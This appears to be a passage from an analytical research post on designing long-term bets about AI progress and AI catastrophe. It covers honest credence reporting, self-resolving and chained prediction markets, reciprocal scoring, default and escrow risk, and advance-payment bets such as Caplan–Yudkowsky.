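MichaelStJules added that an onlooker learns little from who pays whom, because lopsided starting odds can cause payments on their own. Besiroglu suggested looking at large bets, which tend to be less lopsided, and at bets between people whose judgement one trusts. MichaelStJules asked how anyone could tell which bets were too lopsided when both sides may be hiding their true credences. Large stakes may lead people to negotiate the opening price more carefully, but they don't make the later reports more honest. The gain from exaggerating grows in proportion to the contract, so honesty depends on how large the follow-up bet is relative to the contract.

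Bettors could also offset the follow-up bet with other bets on the same or a closely related question. A commenter thought that having to accept either side could keep people honest if they couldn't do this, and Besiroglu agreed. Suppose a prediction market prices the claim at $0.60. A bettor who has to buy the follow-up contract can sell the same claim on the market, which makes their gain or loss certain. For someone who does this, the break-even report is 60%, whatever they believe.

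Offsetting a bet takes some effort, and Oechssler and Roomets cite experiments in which people usually ignored even obvious opportunities to hedge. Many private bets on AI also have no close match on a market. But the people most likely to accept a complicated series of contracts are probably also the most likely to notice an opportunity to hedge.

### Possible repairs

Choosing the size of each follow-up bet at random from the agreed range wouldn't make bettors more honest, because a bettor who cares about expected profit would respond only to the average size.

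Opening the follow-up bets to outsiders would make it harder to predict who will take which side. But the calculation is the same as for an unknown opponent, with G describing the outsiders' credences. If those credences were spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the outsiders bet heavily, a believer with a credence of 80% would do best to report about 65%. The believer would also need enough money to honour all those bets.

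One commenter compared the proposal to a property tax associated with the economist Glen Weyl. Posner and Weyl (2016), in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, propose that owners state the value of their property, pay tax on that value and sell to anyone who offers that price. Owners then have a reason not to overstate the value, because they would pay more tax, or understate it, because they might have to sell too low. Weyl and Zhang (2021), in *Depreciating Licenses*, analyse a related scheme in which, without a fee, licence owners ask for more than the licence is worth to them, and they exaggerate less as the fee rises. In an earlier version, they suggested choosing the fee by observing how often licences change hands. A regulator with many licences can do this, but two people with one bet have no such record to learn from.

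A random price is more promising than a random size. After both bettors report their credences, the intermediary could draw a price between $0 and $1. Each bettor would buy a contract from the other if the price was below their own report and sell one if it was above. A bettor who misreports their credence then risks a bad trade and can't improve the price. Oechssler and Roomets used a method like this to measure how much participants valued uncertain assets.

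On average, this gives the same incentive as a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which people get their best expected score by reporting honestly. When the claim resolves, whoever has the worse Brier score could pay the other $K times the difference. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) developed a betting scheme for larger groups on this principle, in which the winners' gains always equal the losers' losses.

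The early payment still distorts the reports, but the errors cancel when the reports are averaged. The believer's best report is now q + N/(4K), and the sceptic's is too low by the same amount. With N at $1,000 and K at $2,500, they report 90% and 20% instead of 80% and 30%. The average is still 55%, and the sceptic pays the correct $50.

This repair puts more of the believer's money at risk. With those reports, the believer would owe $1,925 if the claim turned out false, compared with $500 in the original bet. The repair also depends on a payment in the distant future. If both bettors discount at 15% over the remaining seven years, the believer reports 100% and the sceptic about 3%, and the payment falls from $50 to $17. And if the believer would value money a tenth as much after AGI, a believer who thinks the claim is 80% likely would do best under the scoring rule alone by reporting 29%.

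The bet sizes also have to be fixed before anyone reports. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* describes a version of this rule for friendly bets, in which the stakes are smaller when the two reports are closer. With a maximum stake of $10, Artem expects to make $0.40 by honestly reporting 80% and only $0.18 by claiming 65%. But if, after they report, he can persuade Baani to multiply the stakes by ten, lying becomes the better choice. Letting the bettors negotiate the size of follow-up bets within a range would create the same opportunity.

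In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews ways to reward honest reports and recommends scoring people against the outcome whenever possible. When the score is the only reward, a proper scoring rule encourages honesty even if there is only some chance that the answer will be checked. Here the score competes with a certain early payment, so halving the chance of a clear resolution doubles the exaggeration. Lehmann also warns that incentives don't work if people can't see how their reports affect their rewards. Most people can understand having to bet at the figure they name, but fewer will work out how a difference in Brier scores should affect their report.

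For small public bets, concern for reputation may do more to keep reports honest than any of these rules. About seven months after making the 2022 offer, Barnett announced that he would probably lose. Under a repeated contract with a total pot of $2,000, he would have lost $100 for every ten points he moved his report against himself, and he might well have accepted that loss to keep his readers' trust. But readers can catch only large exaggerations, such as a report of 100% from someone who has publicly said 80%. They can't tell whether a person who reports 85% believes 80%. Concern for reputation may also make some people reluctant to admit publicly that they have changed their minds.

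## Settling on later opinion instead of the outcome

Even if both bettors report honestly, a repeated contract pays a bettor early for a correct view only if the opponent has started to agree. Several other designs also settle on later opinion, paying people by what others believe at a later date instead of by the outcome.

The truth can still influence such payments, because evidence changes what people believe. Suppose a contract pays $N if a claim is true and costs p, and a bettor has a credence of q. Let s be the share of the gap between p and q that the bettor expects opinion to close, on average, before the payment date. The bettor's expected profit is then

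N × s × (q − p).

A bettor with a correct view expects to earn as much from later opinion as from the outcome if s is 1, and nothing from later opinion if s is 0. Someone who discounts at 15% a year should prefer to settle on opinion after two years, rather than wait eight years for the outcome, only if s is above about 43%.

A bettor who thinks that people in two years will know everything the bettor knows now, and interpret it the same way, should expect s to be 1. People who bet against each other usually don't think this. They may expect events to persuade the other side eventually, but not by a particular date.

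### Traders who have to sell early

Financial economists have studied the same problem in traders who can't hold an investment until the truth comes out. In *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993), a trader may have private news about a distant event but has to sell before it happens. Trading is costly, so a trader with good news buys only if another informed trader is likely to push up the price before the first one sells. The second trader has to make the same judgement about the one after. News therefore reaches the price only if there is likely to be an unbroken chain of informed traders from now until the event.

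A made-up example shows how the chain can break. A contract costs 50 cents, and a trader who must sell after a year hears news that makes the claim 60% likely. Buying and selling costs 1.5 cents per contract, and the 50 cents would have earned 2.5 cents elsewhere, so the trade costs 4 cents in all. If another informed trader buys before the sale, the price rises to 60 cents. Otherwise it stays at 50 cents. The news spreads slowly, so another informed trader is more likely to appear as the event gets closer.

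| Years left when the trader buys | Chance that another informed trader appears before the sale | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not needed, because the claim resolves | 6 cents |
| 2 | 70% | 3 cents |
| 3 | 50% | 1 cent |
| 4 | 30% | −1 cent |
| 5 | 10% | −4 cents |

With four years left, the trader would need a 40% chance that another buyer will follow, so buying isn't worthwhile. With five years left, it isn't worthwhile however likely another informed trader is to appear, because that trader would have four years left and wouldn't buy either. The news therefore doesn't affect the price until three years before the claim resolves, even though some people knew it earlier. Dow and Gorton reach the same general conclusion, that informed traders wait until the event is close enough.

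Interest on stakes makes the chain longer. If it covered the lost 2.5 cents, the trade would cost only 1.5 cents. The trader with four years left would then expect to make 1.5 cents, but the trader with five years left would still stay out. Someone who could hold the contract until it resolved would expect to make about 8.5 cents at any of these dates, without relying on later traders to follow.

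Besiroglu's bettors can keep their positions in this way by renewing their contract in full at each review. They face the short-term trader's problem only if they plan to leave early or renew for a smaller amount, both of which his rules allow.

### Why traders prefer quick information

In *Are Financial Markets Too Short-Term?*, the economist Robin Hanson considers traders who choose what to research. Some information, such as a price change that has just happened on another exchange, matters only for an instant. Other information, such as whether an innovation will succeed, may take years to become widely known. Traders can profit from either kind only until everyone else has it.

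Hanson argues that information has more social value when it moves the price further and when it stays relevant longer, because more decisions can then use the corrected price. The trader's revenue grows in the same way, and so does the cost of the money tied up in the trade. If nothing else mattered, private incentives would roughly match social value at any horizon.

But traders have two reasons to favour quick information. Slow information tends to come in large pieces, and traders often lack the capital to profit from it fully. Ambitious traders also want to prove their ability within a career, which is easier with many fast trades than with a few that take decades. Hanson tentatively concludes that traders give slow information too little attention. He had hoped to report on a test of a market design meant to favour it, but nobody ran the test.

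Bettors' records from two-year reviews would partly measure how well they predict changes in opinion, which a person can do well without knowing much about AI.

### Chains of yearly markets

*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes splitting a distant question into a series of short ones. Its example is whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. If No costs $0.90 with six and a half years to go, someone certain of No earns only about 1.6% a year. Under the proposal, traders in a 2024 market would forecast the 2025 market's price 30 days after that market opens. Traders in the 2025 market would do the same for the 2026 market, and so on until a final market in 2030. Software could create these markets automatically, perhaps every month.

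A commenter on the post asks how each link would resolve, and both obvious answers have problems. Suppose each link pays out based on whether the next market's price is above 50%, and the final question is whether a die rolled in 2030 will show a six. The final market would trade at about 17%, so the one before it would resolve as No, and every earlier market would trade close to zero.

If each link instead pays the next market's price, traders again discount the price for the wait. Suppose everyone is certain of No and wants to earn 5% a year. They would pay at most $0.95 for No in the last one-year market, $0.91 in the one before it and $0.75 in the sixth from last, the same as for a single six-year contract. The comment suggests betting with play money that can be used only from 2030, which would compensate for the wait in much the same way as interest.

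The chain releases traders' money on a fixed date each year, but it also carries mistakes from later markets into earlier ones. If traders in 2026 expect the 2027 market to be ten points too high, even those who know the correct figure will profit by raising the 2026 price. The last market limits this because it resolves on the outcome, but a trader who leaves after an earlier market is paid according to the next market's price, whatever the outcome.

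### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, go further and remove the outcome altogether. They designed their market mainly for questions that nobody can check, but also suggest it for events in the distant future. It works as follows:

1. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, has some evidence of their own and reports a probability once.
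2. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. When it closes, the last report takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last k people receive a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else according to how much their report improved on the one before it, judged against the last report.

If the previous report was q₀, a person reports q and the last report is r, the payment is proportional to

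r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

Suppose the organiser multiplies this by $100, and someone moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the last report is 80%, they gain about $17, and if it is 40%, they lose about $17. The most profitable report is whatever they expect the last report to be, on average. Repeating the previous figure earns nothing, so people can't make money by all giving the same answer.

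The closing probability determines how long the market lasts on average. An organiser who wants to score about 40 people and pay a flat fee to the last ten needs about 50 reports, which is the average number at a closing probability of 2%. Each participant then has about an 18% chance of being among the last ten. The organiser could also run it so that it looks like an ordinary market, where a Yes contract pays $0.80 if the last report is 80%.

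The last reporter should know more than the earlier ones because each report reveals some of its author's evidence. If everyone is honest and reasons in the same way, the last reporter can work out what all the others knew and add their own evidence. An earlier reporter can't predict whether that extra evidence will raise or lower the final estimate, so their best guess of the last report is their own current credence, and they profit most by reporting it honestly.

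But the reporter could try to influence the person whose report decides the payment. Agreeing with the last report pays more when both reports are confident. If the forecast starts at 50%, a person who reports 99% earns about $64 if the last report is also 99%, while a person who reports 60% earns about $2 if the last report is also 60%. A reporter can therefore earn more by exaggerating if later people take the exaggeration as evidence. Hiding the report from the last person would instead tempt the reporter to report something closer to what people believed before they had any private evidence.

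The flat fee for the last k people solves this by separating each scored person from the last one by many other reports. Srinivasan and colleagues show that a reporter can shift the expected last report by at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k.

Here δ measures how informative each person's evidence is at minimum, and η is the lowest probability of seeing any particular piece of evidence. Suppose each person has one yes-or-no clue. This limit falls below one percentage point after 21 reports if the clues are right 80% of the time, and after 149 if they are right 60% of the time.

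Honesty can become the best choice well before then. With clues this simple, only two reports are believable at any point, so even a slight exaggeration would be noticed. By the paper's formula, six later reports are enough in both cases. But when evidence is weak and varies by small degrees, a slight exaggeration is hard to spot, and the formula can require hundreds of later reports.

The result also depends on several assumptions about the people taking part:

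- They care only about their average payment, reason perfectly and know that the others do too.
- They would all have the same credence if they had the same evidence.
- Different evidence always leads to different credences.
- Once the truth is known, one person's evidence gives no further clue to another's.
- Everyone has at least some useful evidence, but nobody's is close to conclusive.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that only the last of these goes beyond the usual theory of prediction markets. Even so, bets on AI fit the list badly. People who follow AI read many of the same papers and posts, so their evidence overlaps. They also disagree about what the evidence means, so a sceptic who arrives last may conclude from twenty confident reports by believers only that believers are overconfident.

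Even under these assumptions, honesty is only one possible equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. In another, everyone swaps the meanings of Yes and No. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such alternatives less plausible. They say the most important next step is to test the market on real people.

### Who could manipulate the result

The blogger Peter McCluskey criticised an earlier version of this idea in 2008. As he understood it, Michael Abramowicz's book *Predictocracy* proposed paying traders according to the market's own price at a later time. McCluskey returned to the question in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024). In an ordinary market, someone who pushes a price away from the truth loses money to traders who push it back, because payments eventually depend on the outcome. If payments depend on a later market price instead, those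 traders have no reliable reward, and a determined manipulator may be able to set whatever price they like.

He considers the design by Srinivasan and colleagues an important improvement. If M of the N traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the deciding report is M/N, or 5% for five manipulators among a hundred traders. Manipulation could then be expensive if the market attracts many honest people. But this figure may be too low, because a manipulator who reports earlier can also mislead the honest person who reports last. The effect should fade as more honest people report in between, but only if they recognise that the report was misleading or have enough evidence to outweigh it.

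McCluskey thinks it is reasonable to assume that traders are honest if there is even a small chance that the outcome will settle the market, but less reasonable if everyone knows it never will. He expects the design to be useful mainly for questions where later traders will know more but may never know for certain. One of his examples is whether, in spring 2020, a social media site should have suppressed claims that COVID came from a laboratory. An ordinary market already works well for questions such as who will be president on a given date.

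McCluskey would also like to see a market on whether AI will destroy humanity. Settling it on later opinion could pay believers before their winnings became worthless, if people learned more about the danger while there was still time to act. He thinks this is the more likely scenario, with weak evidence building up about things such as how quickly AI improves and how far ahead the leader is. But if AI seemed harmless until it was too late, believers would never get paid, so the price would understate the danger from sudden scenarios. He still prefers good incentives in some scenarios to none, and expects the new design to improve prediction markets modestly.

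### Forecasting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) replaces the outcome with the opinions of a separate group. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

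Settling on later opinion can fail if people expect others to be lazy. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no one gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and that hard work leads everyone to the same answer, they have to work hard to match her.

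Forecasters may also leave out something they know if they doubt that the other group knows it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. However, the article affects rewards only if whoever finds it persuades enough teammates to move the median. An unusual argument about AI might reach everyone on the team but convince too few of them to do that.

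Two friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance. Suggested precautions include making teams anonymous, monitoring people's reasoning and comparing each person with several groups.

The first of the paper's two studies tested whether the method makes forecasts more accurate. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online (after exclusions) answered ten questions about 30 June, on topics including COVID cases, oil prices, share prices and the weather. One group competed for $100 prizes, scored against the outcomes with a version of the Brier score. Another competed for the same prizes by predicting the answers of superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. A control group could win $100 only through a random draw. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions, with prizes based on the outcomes.

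| Group | People | Median error score (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Paid by outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Paid by superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

The two groups with accuracy prizes were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, the group paid by outcomes did slightly better than the other prize group (−0.61 against −0.51, where lower is better).

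Lehmann points out that this experiment tested only part of the method. The ordinary participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of expert superforecasters, who were trying to predict the truth, whereas in the full method two similar groups predict each other. Participants probably assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which gave them a good reason to look for it. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding than people recruited online.

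In the second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters did predict each other's estimates. For two weeks in summer 2020, they estimated how many people in the US would die of COVID in 2020 and 2021, with and without various government policies. The 13 options included a national mask mandate, school closures and two combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies' effects in 2020 in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. They expected the largest effect from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives that year.

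Agreement between the teams doesn't show that either was right. Nobody can observe what an untried policy would have done, but we can check the forecasts that assumed no new policies. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the reported figure was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the US had already reported almost 317,000 deaths by late September. No comparable group was paid by outcomes, so we can't tell how much the scoring contributed to these errors, but it did let the two teams reward each other for estimates that turned out to be far too low.

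In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

### Experiments with balls and urns

A market that settles on its own price could turn into what John Maynard Keynes called a beauty contest, in which people choose the faces they expect others to choose instead of the ones they find prettiest. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest that this needn't happen. Traders need something to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can all be sure the others have noticed. They may therefore answer it as if their payments depended on the truth. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams call this the face value hypothesis, and note that stock traders often respond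 to companies' profits even though no final event reveals what a share is worth.

They tested the idea with six people over ten rounds. In each round, three people traded in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one, betting on how likely a ball drawn from an urn was to be black. The traders learned the colours of five balls drawn from the urn, one each minute. The market closed without warning between one and two minutes after the last draw, so traders couldn't safely wait to place a large final bet. The ordinary market paid according to the actual share of black balls, and the self-resolving one paid according to its closing price.

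The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, against 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Most of that difference came from one round in which 28% of the balls were black. The self-resolving market closed at 24% and the ordinary one at 72%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say their sample was too small for statistical conclusions and present the experiment as a case study.

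After the experiment, four of the six could clearly explain how the two payment rules differed. One of them said they couldn't see anything to do in the self-resolving market but use the draws and assume others were doing the same. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the closing price as the market's judgement of the probability.

In a larger study with the same main title, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that the two kinds of market were almost equally accurate on average. Their prices also moved together more closely than those of markets paired at random. Lehmann is cautious about this result. Participants traded play money for about ten minutes, with a small bonus for the most successful trader, and few passed a test of whether they understood the rules. People who don't know that the closing price decides their reward will naturally trade as they would in an ordinary market.

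*Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared an ordinary market with three whose payoffs didn't depend on the outcome. One closed at a random time, one at a fixed time, and one paid according to its average price. According to Lehmann, all three were slightly less accurate than the ordinary market, but the 78 participants did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions under any of the rules. If the participants knew almost nothing about the answers, the experiment can't show much about which rule gets people to reveal what they know.

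Lehmann's main objection is that a self-resolving market amounts to a "bubble without a fundamental value". A share can pay dividends, and an ordinary prediction contract eventually pays $1 or nothing. But if the closing price alone decides what a contract is worth, a price of $0.80 can be right simply because people expect others to pay $0.80. The payment rule doesn't require people to tell the truth, though they may still do so because it is the obvious thing to do or because they prefer to.

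### From next month's weather to the next decade

In all these comparisons with ordinary scoring, the organisers either knew the answer from the start or could check it soon. That let them measure accuracy but left out the difficulties of a long horizon. People interpret the colour of a ball in much the same way, and more draws bring them closer to the right figure, whereas two people can watch AI improve for five years and disagree more than before about when it will transform the economy.

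There is almost no evidence on decade-long questions. Lehmann discusses a 2020 experiment by Mandal and colleagues that was meant to support long-term forecasting, but its method had little to do with long horizons, and its participants did worse on average than random guessing. In a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues, experts forecast energy prices years ahead and were scored with a rule based on other people's answers. For Australian oil prices, the rule gave high scores to forecasts of an 11–25% rise and to forecasts of a rise above 50%, but a negative score to forecasts in between, which a rule that rewarded closeness to the truth wouldn't do.

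In 2023, Atanasov and colleagues tested whether closeness to the crowd's forecast could identify good forecasters before questions resolved. In one dataset, closeness to the crowd predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy very well, often better than their past record did. In the other, it barely predicted accuracy, and Lehmann found no explanation for the difference.

Repeating a scheme for many rounds can also give people time to learn how to exploit it. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants earned money when their reports matched in certain ways. They soon began to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and people on a fixed wage were more truthful. But telling the truth took no effort in that experiment, so the fixed wage had an advantage that it wouldn't have on a hard forecasting question. Besiroglu's bettors are less exposed because they pay each other, so whatever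 one gains from a false report, the other loses, whereas two forecasters paid by an organiser can both profit.

Choice-matching, a method by Cvitanić and colleagues, still ties payment to facts that can be checked. Lehmann illustrates it by pairing a question about how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 with one about whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. People who give similar answers about 2100 form a group. Each is paid partly for their own accuracy about 2030 and partly for the group's. A fusion sceptic should then prefer to join the other sceptics, expecting their 2030 forecasts to be more accurate. This works only if views on the two questions are closely correlated. In a Polish survey that used the method to ask what people would pay for solar panels and for planting trees, only 54% thought the two amounts would rise together.

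Bettors could apply this research more simply by settling each review on the median credence of an outside panel. Suppose a believer and a sceptic have the earlier $1,000 contract, priced at $0.50, and the panel's median after two years is 60%. The sceptic pays $100, and neither bettor can change that amount by exaggerating, because it no longer depends on their own reports. But panel members need a reason to think carefully. Paying ten people $30 an hour for two hours would cost $600, so a panel makes sense only if many bets share it.

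The bettors would also have to agree on who should sit on the panel. Graefe and Weinhardt tried a similar approach in 2008, settling long-term markets on the prices of a separate market for experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams object that this requires knowing in advance who the experts are, and people betting on AI timelines may disagree about that too. The believer may suspect that people with good records on short questions are too slow to expect sudden change, while the sceptic may suspect that AI researchers are too enthusiastic about their own field.

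## Default, escrow, payment in advance and the cost of renewal

Whether a bet settles on the outcome or on a panel's opinion, it carries counterparty risk, which is the risk that the other side, or whoever holds the money, won't pay the winner. Bettors can reduce this risk, but usually only by locking up money or by trusting somebody else instead.

### How default changes the odds

Suppose two people make an unfunded bet at even odds, each risking $S. One of them expects to win with probability p and would certainly pay if they lost, but thinks there is a chance d that a losing opponent wouldn't. That person's expected profit is

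p × (1 − d) × S − (1 − p) × S,

which is zero when p = 1/(2 − d). If d is 20%, the break-even credence rises from 50% to 56%. At other odds, someone risking $a to win $b needs a credence of a/(a + (1 − d)b). For a taker of the 3:1 bet in the 2022 offer, a 20% risk of default raises the break-even credence from 75% to 79%.

Grilo worked through a case like this when discussing his standing offer of January 2025 to bet $10,000 on whether superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of 2028. Someone who was 60% confident of winning, and thought Grilo was 80% likely to pay if he lost, would expect to gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 8% of the stake, or $800. If Grilo were sure to pay, the same person would expect to gain $2,000.

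The risk of default grows with the horizon, because the loser has more time to die, run out of money, lose touch or dispute the rules. If 3% of bettors became unable or unwilling to pay each year, the probability of default, d, would be about 6% after two years and 22% after eight.

People who might not pay also find more bets attractive. At even odds against a reliable opponent, someone who would pay half the time after losing needs only a 33% credence in winning to break even. Their acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of what they believe, and a bettor who advertises for opponents may attract too many people who might not pay.

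An opponent's default matters only if the bettor wins, and in bets on AI, default may be more likely in that case than the opponent's general reliability suggests. Banks call this wrong-way risk. For example, an opponent who bet on fast progress may have their savings in AI shares and lose them in the same crash that loses them the bet, while one who bet against AGI may lose their job to it just as the debt falls due.

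### Relying on reputation

Some people accept the risk of default even for large sums. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet, agreed in August 2026, on whether by the end of 2033 US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen risk $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The amounts rise with consumer prices. Nobody hands over a stake in advance, and the terms describe the bet as "an honor commitment backed by reputation".

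At these odds, each side breaks even at a 20% chance of fast growth. If each thought the other had a 20% chance of defaulting, the first three would need to put the chance of fast growth above 24%, and Moll and Ho would need to put it below 17%. So a risk of default rules out bets between people whose views are fairly close. The five split their wager into three bets between pairs, so nobody has to cover another person's debt. But Albanie and Cohen both depend on Ho, who would owe them $100,000 each.

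The blogger jefftk, in *Long Term Bets*, says that confirming a bet by email and trusting the other person is by far the easiest method, and the one he has used most. For larger sums or less trusted opponents, he suggests that both people pay into an investment account and the winner take the balance. He notes that the opponent could still cheat or disappear, and that the money is locked up until the bet ends.

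### Escrow and its price

In escrow, a third party holds both stakes until the bet resolves. The loser can't refuse to pay, but both sides give up what their money could have earned in that time.

Escrow that pays no interest is an expensive way to protect a long bet against default. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, an eight-year bet at even odds has a break-even credence of 74% when the stakes sit in such an account. An unfunded bet would have the same break-even credence if the risk of default were about 65%. If the account pays 3.50%, as Kalshi does, the break-even credence falls to 56%, equivalent to a 22% risk of default. For a two-year bet, escrow without interest raises the break-even credence only as much as a 19% risk of default would.

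Long Bets, a website run by the Long Now Foundation since 2002, offers escrow for bets of at least two years. Each side deposits the same amount, at least $200, so the odds are always even. The winner's chosen charity receives both stakes plus half the investment income, according to *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (jefftk, 2019). The foundation keeps the other half. Whoever publishes the original prediction pays a $50 fee.

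Gwern, a writer with a long record of public forecasts, evaluated the site in 2017 as a way to raise money for charity. He assumed that the stakes would earn 3% a year, while a donor could earn 7% from shares and give the money away later. After t years, the bet beats investing only if

2 × p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t.

| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% |
| 5 years | 60% |
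| 10 years | 73% |
| 15 years | 89% |
| More than about 18 years | No chance is high enough |

Gwern called 3% optimistic because of the foundation's share. If the fund earns 3% and the foundation keeps half, a ten-year bettor needs an 85% chance of winning.

By February 2017 the site had only 29 registered bets. Those still open held about $1.04 million, and all but $41,800 of that was in one bet, in which Warren Buffett backed the S&P 500 share index against hedge funds. Even these bettors avoided the site's fund, putting the original $640,000 into a US government bond and later into shares of Buffett's company. Gwern found about 41 predictions that he thought were worth betting against, but few or none of the people who made them accepted a bet. He blamed the site's failure on the fixed odds, poor returns and neglect, and recommended closing it.

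Gwern also found that false predictions outnumbered true ones by more than three to one among the expired predictions, although the predictors were in effect offering even odds. In principle, an opponent could have made a good profit by betting against all of them. But a prediction on Long Bets doesn't oblige the predictor to bet, and Gwern expected most to back out or quibble when someone tried to hold them to it. Escrow can't solve this problem because it only protects against default once someone has agreed to bet.

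### The Turing test bet

In the site's first bet, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by convincing human judges in conversation that it was a person, before the end of 2029. On Gwern's assumptions about returns, the $20,000 pot would grow to about $45,000 over nearly 28 years, whereas $10,000 in shares would grow to about $65,000. Each man's charity would therefore have received more if he had invested his $10,000 in shares for it than if he won the bet. The men may have cared more about publicity, which they have had since 2002.

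Kurzweil (2002) published rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* that allow for the length of the wait. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation can appoint someone who shares his views to the committee that runs the test. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Kurzweil can call for a test before 2029, but he has to provide or raise the money for it.

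The bet appears to be still open in December 2026, though the evidence has shifted in Kurzweil's favour. In experiments described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, people chatted with a person and an AI model for five minutes, then had to pick the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time when it wasn't. Conversations in a replication lasted 15 minutes, far short of the bet's two hours. However, much stronger models now exist. Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked whether an AI would pass on the bet's own terms, and by October 2025 forecasters gave it an 85% chance.

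### When the holder of the money fails

Escrow protects a bettor against an opponent who won't pay, but the bettor then depends on the escrow holder staying solvent. Gwern considered this risk for Long Bets and found the foundation's finances healthy. He also knew of no complaints about how it had judged its expired bets.

The Dublin exchange Intrade stopped all trading and froze its bank accounts on 10 March 2013, citing possible financial irregularities. Customers would receive nothing until it had finished investigating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Irish online betting site Intrade shuts down over 'irregularities'*. A month later, Intrade couldn't pay its customers in full. The Irish Times' *Betting exchange plans legal action to recover $3.5 million* reported that the company had discovered undisclosed payments to its former director John Delaney, who had died in 2011, and to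 other people, and that it planned to sue for $3.5 million.

Intrade also ended every open bet. It told customers that it had settled all contracts at "fair market value" as of that evening, in a notice that the economist Sethi quotes in *A Prediction Market Mystery*. Anyone who had bought a contract on a distant event because they thought the market had mispriced it therefore received the market's price, or a claim to it, instead of a payment based on the outcome.

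The year before, a British betting firm called WorldSpreads had collapsed after mixing its customers' money with its own. The UK regulator, the FCA, estimated in *News for WorldSpreads Customers* that about £13 million was missing. Keeping customers' money separate reduces this risk, but bettors can rarely check that a firm does so. A 1% chance each year of losing everything lowers a long-term bettor's expected return by about one percentage point a year, so a position earning 3.50% would in effect earn about 2.5%.

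### Paying the believer in advance

A person who expects AI to end the world cannot use winnings paid afterwards. A sceptic can instead pay this believer at the start, and the believer repays a larger sum later if the world survives. The believer can spend the money in the meantime, and only the sceptic has to worry about default.

Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether AI that nobody controls will end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). If it hasn't, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under their terms, the world has survived if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan's heirs can collect the debt, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay it if that heir inherited more than $200 from him. If the official price index becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another or ask a third party.

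Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn used a similar design in 2024. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo planned to send the money to an animal welfare charity. The bet was worthwhile to Grilo if he could expect to get at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%. Colbourn gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving that long, so he expected to repay about as much as he had received. He also thought that €10,000 would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than twice that amount in 2028.

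A range of repayments can suit both sides. Suppose the bet lasts ten years and each person discounts at 5% a year, so that $1 now is worth $1.63 at the end. A believer who gives catastrophe a probability q repays only if the world survives, and so should accept any repayment up to

1.63 / (1 − q)

for each dollar received. At a credence of 50%, this is $3.26. A sceptic who rules out catastrophe but thinks the believer has a probability d of defaulting needs at least

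1.63 / (1 − d),

which is $2.04 if d is 20%. They can agree on anything in between.

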